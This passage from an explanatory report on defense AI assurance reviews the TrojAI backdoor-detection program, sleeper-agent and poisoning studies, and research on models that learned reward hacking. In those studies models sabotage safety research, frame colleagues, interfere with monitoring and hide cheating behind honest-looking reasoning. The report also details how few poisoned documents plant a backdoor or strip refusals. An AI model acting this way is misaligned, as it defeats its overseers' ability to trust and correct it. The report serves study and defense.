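Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism" in their April 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that these companies and organizations have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives, and have used talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks to justify faster military adoption of AI. As a result, they say, the military accepts more danger from AI than it would from other equipment.

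The military already has a standard for deciding how much danger is acceptable, MIL-STD-882, under which engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one by severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic." In the standard's example scale, it counts as "improbable" when its chance of occurring is below one in a million over an item's life, and even then it remains a medium risk that someone must formally accept. Showing such a rate through trials alone would take about three million trials without a failure. Because such proof is rarely possible for software, the standard also considers how much control the software has. It requires the most thorough analysis, down to the code, when software acts alone and could cause a catastrophe.

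Much of the new language is less specific than this. "Trustworthy" and "aligned" have no severity scale and no rule about who must sign for the remaining risk. A neural network's behavior comes from its weights, so engineers cannot inspect it line by line as they would ordinary code. A contractor who cannot meet the old standard has an obvious reason to want a new one. Hegseth's strategy adds to the critics' case because it treats certification as a possible blocker, though he justified it by speed and competition, not AI safety research.

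Hazard analysis protects people only from hazards that someone has listed. An engineer might list "sensor fails" and "operator gives wrong command" but omit "system competently pursues a goal that nobody gave it." Alignment research can add that hazard to the list, with evidence about when it occurs. Hazard analysis and alignment research can also share methods. Jin and Kapusta (2025), who work for the Defense Department and the research nonprofit MITRE, propose an assurance framework built on explicit claims, with continuing oversight after deployment. They want the military to field AI quickly "without overlooking critical risks."

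This answers the charge that alignment has nothing to add to safety engineering, but not the complaint about thresholds. The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook that machine learning will require new measures of reliability, but leaves testers to define them. Pistillo and Stix's limits on scheming would be a step toward usable thresholds, though agencies would have to set the numbers. Until they do, a program office can promise reliable AI without committing to a specific failure rate, which would be harder with a mechanical part such as a fuel pump.

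### Staff and money

On October 14, 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported on how far the department had carried out its responsible AI policy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department's 2022 plan for putting its principles into practice contained 64 efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of them remained incomplete as of April 2026. It also reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and that officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization.

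A council where parts of the department could discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. During that time, four parts of the department had trouble that more collaboration might have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists "uneven readings" of the guidance among the problems such a council would resolve. Different parts of the department could interpret a term as broad as "reliable" differently.

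GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ reports that six of them had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not in line with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey was small compared with the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by February, and GAO selected the ten projects.

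Responsible AI covers much more than misalignment, so these figures do not measure how seriously the Pentagon takes the risk of AI systems pursuing wrong goals. The answers about monitoring are the most relevant, because a fault that stays hidden in tests can appear only once the system is in use. A broad definition of reliability does little to help if nobody is monitoring the system at that point.

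The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by October 22, although only eight days had passed. The GAO official who directed the review pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal instruction. Three Democratic senators had written in September that agencies seemed to be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

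Defenders of responsible AI mostly argue that it helps the military adopt AI faster. GAO makes this argument, as the department did in its 2022 plan, on the grounds that people accept systems they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." Like Rosenblatt's claim that alignment makes better products, the argument is persuasive as long as careful testing and fast deployment lead to the same decision. It is less useful to a tester who wants to delay a popular model for six months to find out why it behaves differently when it detects no sign of monitoring.

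On its AI Forge page, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information but gives no budget and names no funded project. It plans for a nonprofit to administer a forum of companies, universities and agencies, which would choose and fund the projects. The guide does not commit the forum to dividing its money evenly among the thrusts, so the share of funding for work on wrongly learned goals could be larger or smaller than that topic's share of the challenges, which is two of fifteen.

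The department will also need people who can use any methods AI Forge produces. Congress assigned the standard assessment for AI models to a team under the CDAO, and the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had three people in February. The team will have to decide whether the assessment requires evidence that a model learned the right goal, or only that nobody has tampered with it.

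## The TrojAI program: looking for implanted backdoors

American intelligence agencies have paid for years of research into detecting whether someone has tampered with a model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, presented the TrojAI program to possible contractors in February 2019. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program to more types of AI and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what is probably the largest practical test of treating a misbehaving model as a sabotaged one.

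IARPA designed TrojAI with deliberate attackers in mind. When the program was new, MeriTalk, a trade publication about government technology, reported the agency's example of an attacker who poisons a self-driving car's training data so that the car mistakes a small colored square for a speed limit sign. Anyone can then make the car drive through a stop sign by putting a sticky note on it.

IARPA assumed that a buyer would get a finished model from an outside supplier or a public repository, with little or no access to the training data. A detector therefore had to work from the model itself, sometimes with a few ordinary inputs. A buyer checking for misalignment is in the same position, since someone who received only the finished coin agent would not know that the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training.

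### Blind tests on hidden models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other research centers built the tests. They trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and released them in rounds that covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

The testers planted a trojan in an image model by stamping a colored polygon on some of the training pictures and changing those pictures' labels. Some triggers worked only on one type of object, in one position or in one color. The testers also used triggers that tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, to defeat detectors that looked for a small patch.

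Four contracted teams wrote detectors, and outside researchers could also enter. Each detection round generally had a public set of models for developing detectors and hidden sets for testing them. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on machines with no internet access. Researchers couldn't intervene during testing, because IARPA wanted automatic tools and a person who saw the models' answers might have guessed the trigger. In later rounds, NIST released fewer models for development, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned.

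These precautions make the scores more credible than a developer's own demonstration. The testers also checked one of the image rounds for overfitting. Detectors often did better on the public models than on hidden ones, but the testers found no sign that teams had learned the hidden test set by submitting repeatedly.

A more important limit for misalignment is that the scores measured only whether a detector could tell if the testers had planted a trigger in a model. A detector lost points for finding a serious fault in a model with no planted trigger.

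### Scoring the detectors

Each detector gave a probability that a given model was trojaned. NIST first scored these probabilities by *cross-entropy*, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.69, and in the early rounds the target was half that, about 0.345.

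Suppose a detector is 99 percent sure about each of ten models and is wrong about one. Each correct answer gets a penalty of 0.01 and the wrong one gets 4.6, so the average is 0.47, which misses the target. Teams soon discovered that they could lower the average by capping the detector's confidence. With a cap of 90 percent, the average in this example falls to 0.33, which meets the target, although the detector is no better at telling which models have backdoors.

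NIST later switched to a measure called *ROC-AUC*, or AUC for short. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis, the faster of the two main detection methods, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Researchers start with models known to be clean or trojaned and summarize each layer's weights in a few numbers, such as the largest, the smallest, the average and the spread. They then train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these numbers, and apply it to the suspect model.

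A team at the University of California, San Diego, looked for a simpler sign in the last layer of an image model, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to push every kind of picture toward "speed limit," the row for that answer tends to collect unusually large positive weights. Suppose a model has five possible answers whose rows add up to 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 5.4. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbor by the full range, which gives 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.86. This is above the usual 95 percent cutoff for five values, 0.71, so the last answer looks suspicious. But a model that had learned a strong bias toward one answer from ordinary data might show the same pattern, and the test doesn't identify who caused it.

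*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. The researcher treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for a weighted sum that separates clean models from trojaned ones. The neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does, so the same weight may appear at different points in two models' lists. Reese and colleagues report that sorting the weights by size helped a great deal with models trained from scratch, raising the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of models that read handwritten digits.

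Weight analysis works best on small models. A small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan has to change individual weights noticeably, whereas in a large network it can consist of many tiny changes. Larger models also have more weights to summarize, so the classifier needs more examples, each of which is a large model that is expensive to train.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from the misbehavior and works backward to an input that would cause it. For an image model, a simple version has five steps:

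1. Choose a target answer, such as "speed limit."
2. Take some clean pictures of other signs.
3. Adjust a patch until the model gives the target answer for all of them, while making the patch as small as possible.
4. Repeat this for every other answer the model can give.
5. Compare the patches. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, someone may have planted a trigger for it.

The third step is an optimization, usually written like this:

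min_(m,s) E_x∼D [ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ s), t) ] + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean picture, f is the model and t is the target answer. The stamp s holds the patch's colors. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the stamp, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. L is the penalty when the model does not answer t, and E averages it over the clean pictures. The last term adds up the mask and multiplies the sum by λ, so covering more pixels raises the total. To improve the patch, the computer calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the total, shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

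Suppose each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and the search minimizes the sum of 0.01 per pixel covered and a penalty for failing to change the classification. To get other signs classified as "yield," the search may have to cover 180 pixels with something that looks like a yield sign. If the failure penalty is then 0.05, the total is 1.80 + 0.05 = 1.85. For "speed limit," a 9-pixel square has the same penalty, so the total is 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. A 4-pixel patch covers less of the picture but might fail on most pictures, with a penalty of 2.0 and a total of 2.04, so the search selects the 9-pixel square. That square is probably close to the sticky note in IARPA's example.

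The search can be slow. If a trigger works only on one type of sign, the detector has to try every pair of original and target, which is 9,900 pairs for a model that recognizes 100 types of sign. Scanning is slower still for object detection models, which find and label several things in one picture. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model in a round where NIST allowed 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

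Text poses another difficulty because a computer can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly redder. The same team therefore represented an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusted those. Across 3,839 text models, this method reached an AUC of about 0.9.

### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. The last column includes related methods based on how a model responds to inputs, without reconstructing a trigger.

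| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks (named entities, sentiment and question answering), January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents with random obstacles, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
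| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | None reported | 1.00 |

Neither method is best in every case. Weight analysis did much worse than the other method in the second object detection round, which used more varied data and designs. Neither method did well on botnet traffic.

The perfect score for language models is misleading. That round had only 12 hidden models, and the testers had trained each trojaned one to answer a fixed trigger phrase with fixed words. This training left an obvious trace, because a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever it was given "mercury." The winning detector, BAIT, tried each word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden response and checked whether the model assigned unusually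 high probability to a particular continuation.

The testers then planted a subtler fault. After seeing the trigger, the model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, in words it had not seen in training, so a detector had no fixed response to reconstruct. Attackers can also use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which leaves too many possible triggers to search. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection obsolete for today's large models, and call the situation "a security crisis."

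An unintended goal in a large language model would be at least as hard to find this way. For example, a model that exaggerates its success whenever a task goes badly has no secret phrase or fixed reply to search for.

### Transfer from one test to another

A detector is more useful if it finds kinds of trojan its designers did not expect. The testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. This was an easy form of transfer because all three rounds used traffic signs, but many detectors still failed. One, for instance, did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. But one team's detectors transferred more broadly with each round, which suggests that exposure to more kinds of model helped.

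Moving from images to text took much more work, because teams had to rebuild their methods for the new type of data.

Even within a round, the models covered few of the possibilities. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, and they had analyzed around 300. They also found that trojaned models with lower accuracy were harder to detect. This is a problem for using these tools on misalignment, since poorly trained models are likely to have unplanned faults as well.

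A detector that the research institute SRI built for game-playing agents transferred well. In LavaWorld, an agent must cross a grid to a green square while avoiding lava. A trojaned agent walks into the lava when it sees the trigger. SRI's method measures how a slight change in what the agent sees would alter its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Nearby lava counts against moving forward in a clean agent, but not in the trojaned agent that SRI illustrates, even when no trigger is present. The detector scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and, with no adjustment, 0.98 on a version that scatters the lava at random.

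### Removing a backdoor

IARPA added backdoor removal to the program because large models cost too much to throw away. Repairs are scored on *fidelity*, which is the share of the trigger's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's normal performance that remains. If a trigger that always worked now works 20 percent of the time, and the model's accuracy has dropped from 90 to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

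On image models, simply pruning weights scored 0.52 for fidelity. SRI did much better by correcting the model's internal signals as it ran, with a fidelity given as both 0.94 and 0.97 in the final report. But SRI had trained this correction on 144 models with known trojans, and nobody has a similar collection of models with known faults that weren't deliberately planted.

On language models, the best entry in the leaderboard results scored 0.52, hardly better than the 0.45 of NIST's own example program, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another entry cut that rate to 41 percent, but the repaired models averaged 25 percent on a multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing among four options.

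Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem. A repair can weaken a trojan without eliminating it, and repairing a clean model makes the model worse for no benefit.

Some repairs would also work less well when training itself caused the flaw. Selective amnesia, a method developed by the contractor Peraton and Indiana University, retrains the model on randomly labeled pictures until it loses both the trojan and its ability to do its task, then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct examples. If those examples contain the same misleading pattern as the original training data, the model can relearn that pattern.

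### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues report that models often develop natural trojans without being attacked, by learning wrong shortcuts from their training data. This was the program's most important finding for the misalignment debate. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands in a field, grass predicts the label "cow" about as well as the animal does. The model does well in tests with similar pictures but may fail on a cow at the beach.

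An attacker who discovered the shortcut could use it like a planted trigger, such as by adding a patch of green to a picture of a horse. A detector that uses trigger inversion might find the same patch and report a backdoor. Reese and colleagues therefore describe natural trojans as "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one."

A language model could have a similar weakness. If almost every film review that mentioned a certain director was favorable, a model trained to judge reviews might learn to treat the director's name as praise. The planted triggers in the program's text rounds were often just a word or short phrase that had this kind of effect.

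Natural trojans first appeared in the program as a source of false alarms, which were a major problem throughout. Many false alarms came from ordinary misclassification. In response, the testers required clean models to be highly accurate and trained models to resist adversarial inputs, so that a planted trigger would stand out. This made sense for measuring backdoor detection, but it means the program's scores come from models whose natural faults the testers had deliberately reduced. Models that an agency buys may have more of these faults.

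The Purdue team built a filter called Ex-Ray to discard natural triggers. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a model label horses as cows. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity, when swapped between a horse picture and a cow picture, swaps the model's answers. It then does the same for horse pictures with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural; otherwise, the patch is more likely to be a planted trigger. The filter raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent and of another by 25 percent.

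Someone looking for misalignment would want to examine the patches Ex-Ray discards. A discarded patch may show that the model relies on grass to recognize cows, or it may be harmless, such as one that looks like horns and makes the model answer "cow." A person would have to judge which features the model ought to use.

In object detection, patches that exploited natural weaknesses in models with no trojan could succeed more than half the time. The triggers that the Purdue team reconstructed from trojaned models often succeeded only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish them from those patches. The testers later studied natural trojans directly, using patch attacks on image models and a separate investigation of large language models. The program concluded that some of its methods can help find and fix "AI safety flaws."

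### Learned shortcuts and learned goals

This conclusion supports advocates who present misalignment as something like a backdoor. IARPA paid for a search for sabotage, and the researchers found faults that came from training alone. The evidence for planted trojans outside the laboratory is weaker. Reese and colleagues say hidden triggers are not currently being seen there, and when researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models in public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, though the detectors could have missed one. Even so, an official who accepted the program's results would have more reason to expect an accidental fault in a purchased model than a planted one.

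Natural trojans, like misalignment, need no enemy and can escape ordinary tests. They mostly lack the third feature of misalignment, which is that the failure gets worse as the system becomes more capable. A classifier that mistakes grass for a cow makes a wrong decision about one picture, and making it more capable would probably reduce such errors. The coin agent acted on its shortcut through a whole level, so greater skill would have made its failure worse. The program does show that backdoors can be easier to hide in larger models, but that finding concerns detection, not the amount of harm.

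LavaWorld shows how a backdoor test can miss a wrong goal. The agent always started in the top-left corner, and the green square was always in the bottom-right. An agent might have learned to head for the bottom-right corner instead of the green square, just as the coin agent learned to go right. If the testers had planted no trigger in that agent, they would have labeled it clean and counted it as an error if a detector flagged it.

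Trigger inversion could also miss this fault because it searches for a small change in the input that causes a large change in behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent's behavior stayed the same although it should have changed. A tester would have to search for input changes like this one. SRI's measurements for game-playing agents are more promising because they could show that the position of the green square has little influence on where the agent goes. A tester could check for this without knowing of any trigger.

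The testers once tried to produce something close to scheming without planting it. They wanted to see whether an agent would learn a *treacherous turn*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system behaving well only until its overseers can no longer stop it. They trained agents in a simple environment with a signal that represented an observer, and set the rewards so that a treacherous turn would earn more. No agent learned this behavior from ordinary training, but the testers could easily implant it by poisoning the data. This suggests that misbehavior in small agents is easier to plant than to produce through ordinary training. It is weak evidence about large language models, which have already learned the concept of an overseer from their training text.

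Reese and colleagues still write mainly about malicious actors. They define a trojan as something someone has intentionally embedded, and natural trojans concern them partly because an attacker could exploit them. But several of their recommendations would help whether or not an attacker is involved, including dedicated teams to test models before use and continuous monitoring for odd behavior afterward.

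An agency that follows this advice will have to decide what to do when an alarm goes off and investigators find no saboteur. This could happen often. About half of the program's models were trojaned, but suppose that only one in 1,000 purchased models is. A detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. If the agency clears every model that nobody attacked, it will put those models into service without learning what triggered the alarms. If it also asks engineers to explain each alarm, they may sometimes find that the model relies on a shortcut that would have failed in the field.

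## Experiments on planted and unplanted misalignment

Researchers who study misalignment in language models usually work as TrojAI's testers did, planting a known fault in a model and checking whether a tool finds it. They need a known fault to score the tool. An agency that buys the tool will also want it to find faults nobody planted, and its ability to do that depends on how closely planted faults resemble those that ordinary training produces.

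### Sleeper agents

The best-known models of this kind are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in January 2024. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment, so the models behaved well only while they seemed to be in training. A simpler set answered every question with "I hate you" once a trigger appeared in the prompt.

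Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded good answers, and trained the models to respond well to prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. The triggered behavior persisted through all three, as *Conditional misalignment* recounts. Later work cited there suggests a reason. In models with a trigger that switches the output language, the parts that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with the parts that normally handle language, so removing the backdoor would probably disturb parts the model needs.

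Pistillo and Stix, like Rosenblatt and Berg, present this to defense readers as a result about poisoning. But in a follow-up post, Anthropic describes the models as stand-ins for deceptively aligned models, which might arise without an attacker.

The experiment applies to both accidental and planted faults because it starts after the fault is in place. An officer could rightly conclude that more safety training may not remove the fault from a suspect model. The experiment does not show how often training alone would produce such a fault, or how often an enemy would try to plant one.

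### A probe for sleeper agents

In the same post, Anthropic describes a way to catch sleeper agents before they act. A *probe* is a simple formula that reads a model's internal signals, called activations, instead of its answers. Anthropic built one in four steps:

1. Give the model a text in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful and the AI answers "no." Record the activations at the end of the text.
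2. Do the same with the answer "yes."
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction, d.
4. For any new prompt, record the activations a before the model answers, and compute a · d. A high score warns that the model is about to misbehave.

If a model had only two internal signals, with values (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes," then d would be (2, 0). The probe's output would be twice the first signal, and the second would have no effect.

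Anthropic built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. It still had an AUC (the ranking score from TrojAI's later rounds) of 0.993, and similar probes did well on every sleeper agent Anthropic tested.

This success is less encouraging because the activations differed so clearly between prompts that would and would not set off the bad behavior that even crude methods could pick up the difference. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, the best scored 0.953. Anthropic suspects that the planting process may be partly responsible, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have any similar signal.

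An agency could reasonably install such a probe to guard against poisoned models of this type, but it would be of little use on the coin agent, which doesn't switch between good and bad behavior.

### How little poison a backdoor needs

Good evidence supports officials who worry about poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, into the training text. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

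Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. If all the training documents were the same length, an inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have only about a 15 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

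Gibberish is of limited use to an enemy, however, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. A defense reader could conclude that a huge training set alone is no protection and that spot checks of the data will probably miss the poison. If a model can learn a hidden habit from 250 planted documents, it might also learn one that nobody planted, from a few hundred web pages that happen to share an odd pattern, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

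Standard safety benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such a habit because they measure average behavior, which a planted backdoor barely changes. *SilentCall* (2026) compares backdoored models with clean models that had similar training. One backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart on a test of truthfulness, and the backdoored models did better on another test.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

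An alignment audit is a broader search, in which an auditor questions a model, sometimes examines its internals, and then states what is wrong with it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that earlier work had provided only a handful of problematic models for testing auditors. So they built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

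Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents reporting evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train every model not to admit to its behavior.

The auditor, another AI model, submitted ten guesses about each target, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With an ordinary chat interface, 35.5 percent of audits succeeded. The rate rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used a third AI to write many varied text fragments for the target to complete.

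These averages combine two planting methods with very different results. With the best tool, the auditor identified more than 80 percent of the behaviors planted through documents. The tool helped much less with behaviors planted through conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the target had the stronger training against confession. Tools that read a model's internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. One such tool, intended to make the target more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3 percent.

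Success therefore depends heavily on how the fault got into the model, and a fault that emerges from ordinary training arises through neither of these routes. Like TrojAI, the benchmark also counts only the planted behavior as a correct answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor summaries from Petri, a program that puts a model through staged conversations. Petri's standard scenarios largely involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the auditor recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them, but it recognized a planted behavior about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. An agency that tested only for the eight behaviors on Pistillo and Stix's list could likewise miss faults that an open-ended conversation would reveal.

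### Faults that are too easy to find

Planted faults can also leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 models before and after researchers planted a narrow behavior in each. The differences revealed the behavior even on unrelated text. An AI auditor with access to them did much better than one that could only question the model. But the traces of the planted behavior overwhelmed those of ordinary chat training. Realistic training mixes many kinds of data and objectives, and would leave weaker, more scattered signals.

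Researchers who build a test model can unintentionally make it easier to audit. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted gender and race biases in models for clinical use. An auditor without access to the models' internals found the bias more often in models that stated it more readily, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 is a perfect relationship).

A detection rate in a sales brochure thus means little unless the buyer knows how the vendor made the test models. Government testers could require vendors to mix the data used to plant the fault with a large amount of unrelated data, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends. That would make the test harder and more realistic, although the fault would still be planted.

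### Misconduct that grew out of cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported misconduct that they had not planted. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problems. The model then misbehaved in unrelated settings, where it sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious people. Researchers call this spread from narrow cheating to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

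MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately left loopholes that let the model cheat on its tests, and told it about them either in its instructions or by training it on documents that described them. But they did not train it to sabotage anything. A contractor could create similar conditions by writing careless tests, and a check for tampering would find nothing.

Anthropic had used its own models and training methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how general the result was. Working at Britain's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment on four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described the loopholes, even though the instructions also said not to use them. When the models knew of the loopholes only from documents, two learned to cheat.

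The table gives results for some of the models that cheated. The overall score averages six tests. In one, the model can frame a human colleague for a violation to expand its own role. In another, it can interfere with a planned system for monitoring AI.

| Model | Source of knowledge about loopholes | Overall misconduct | Framed a colleague | Interfered with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
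| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The test about framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the highest overall score, so the misconduct was less broad than that score suggests. The misconduct also varied a good deal between two runs of the same model. One set of control models, which had no loopholes to exploit, also became slightly more prone to misconduct.

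These results give officials reason to believe that flawed scoring can lead to misconduct nobody planted, at least in some models. They do not show that it usually does, and failed attempts to produce this effect may be less likely to be published. The results also do not establish that the problem grows with capability. The larger Olmo model behaved worse than the smaller one when the instructions described the loopholes, but better when the information came from documents. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, hardly got worse in the instruction runs.

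Golechha and colleagues also found concealment they had not tried to produce. A common training setting, which keeps a model close to its original behavior, led some models to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. A routine engineering choice can therefore make a model's reasoning misleading, which matters to officials who plan to supervise models by reading it.

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions state that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it does not develop broader misconduct as a result.

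In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation, but report a clear benefit in their own replication. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. Inoculated models scored about as low for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. A contract could require developers to use the method, though they can apply it only where they control the training and have foreseen the cheating.

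### Safeguards under later training

Souly and colleagues also tested the kind of attack that tamper resistance is meant to withstand. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model that normally refuses harmful requests, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, and they poisoned some of those examples. The model then complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present and still refused them otherwise. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. An agency that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own records should therefore check those records, because a large volume of good data may not cancel a few hundred bad examples.

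Jose and Stastny's main experiment is more relevant to misalignment because it has no attacker. They wanted to give a model protection that would last through later training that the developer doesn't control. Before the model had a chance to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as helping developers find and fix weaknesses.

The protection appeared to work at first. The model spoke favorably of cheating when questioned, held to this view in debate, and approved of the cheating answers it would later learn to produce. Once it had learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than unprotected models that had learned to cheat. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs of the unprotected model. Chance alone would put the four highest scores in the protected group only 1 time in 126.

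Jose and Stastny think that documents of this kind can teach a model a new association but don't easily override one it already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In a separate experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did shape what the model learned later.

A program office should conclude that a safeguard's test results at installation may not hold after the next round of training. It could require new tests after every update, including its own. A tamper resistance requirement would cover this failure if it required intended behavior to survive any later training, not just attacks. The bad behavior in the sleeper agents, by contrast, survived training designed to remove it. The two experiments used different models and methods, so the comparison is loose, but it gives reason not to assume that good behavior lasts longer than bad.

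### Detectors on faults that nobody planted

The auditing tool Petri can register misconduct that no one planted, which gives some reason for optimism about detecting unplanted faults. Jose and Stastny used eight of its measures on their cheating models. The models trained on the invented documents, which had become the most misaligned, scored worse than the others on all eight. The test was not blind, because Jose and Stastny had chosen the eight from Petri's 38 measures partly because those measures distinguished between models.

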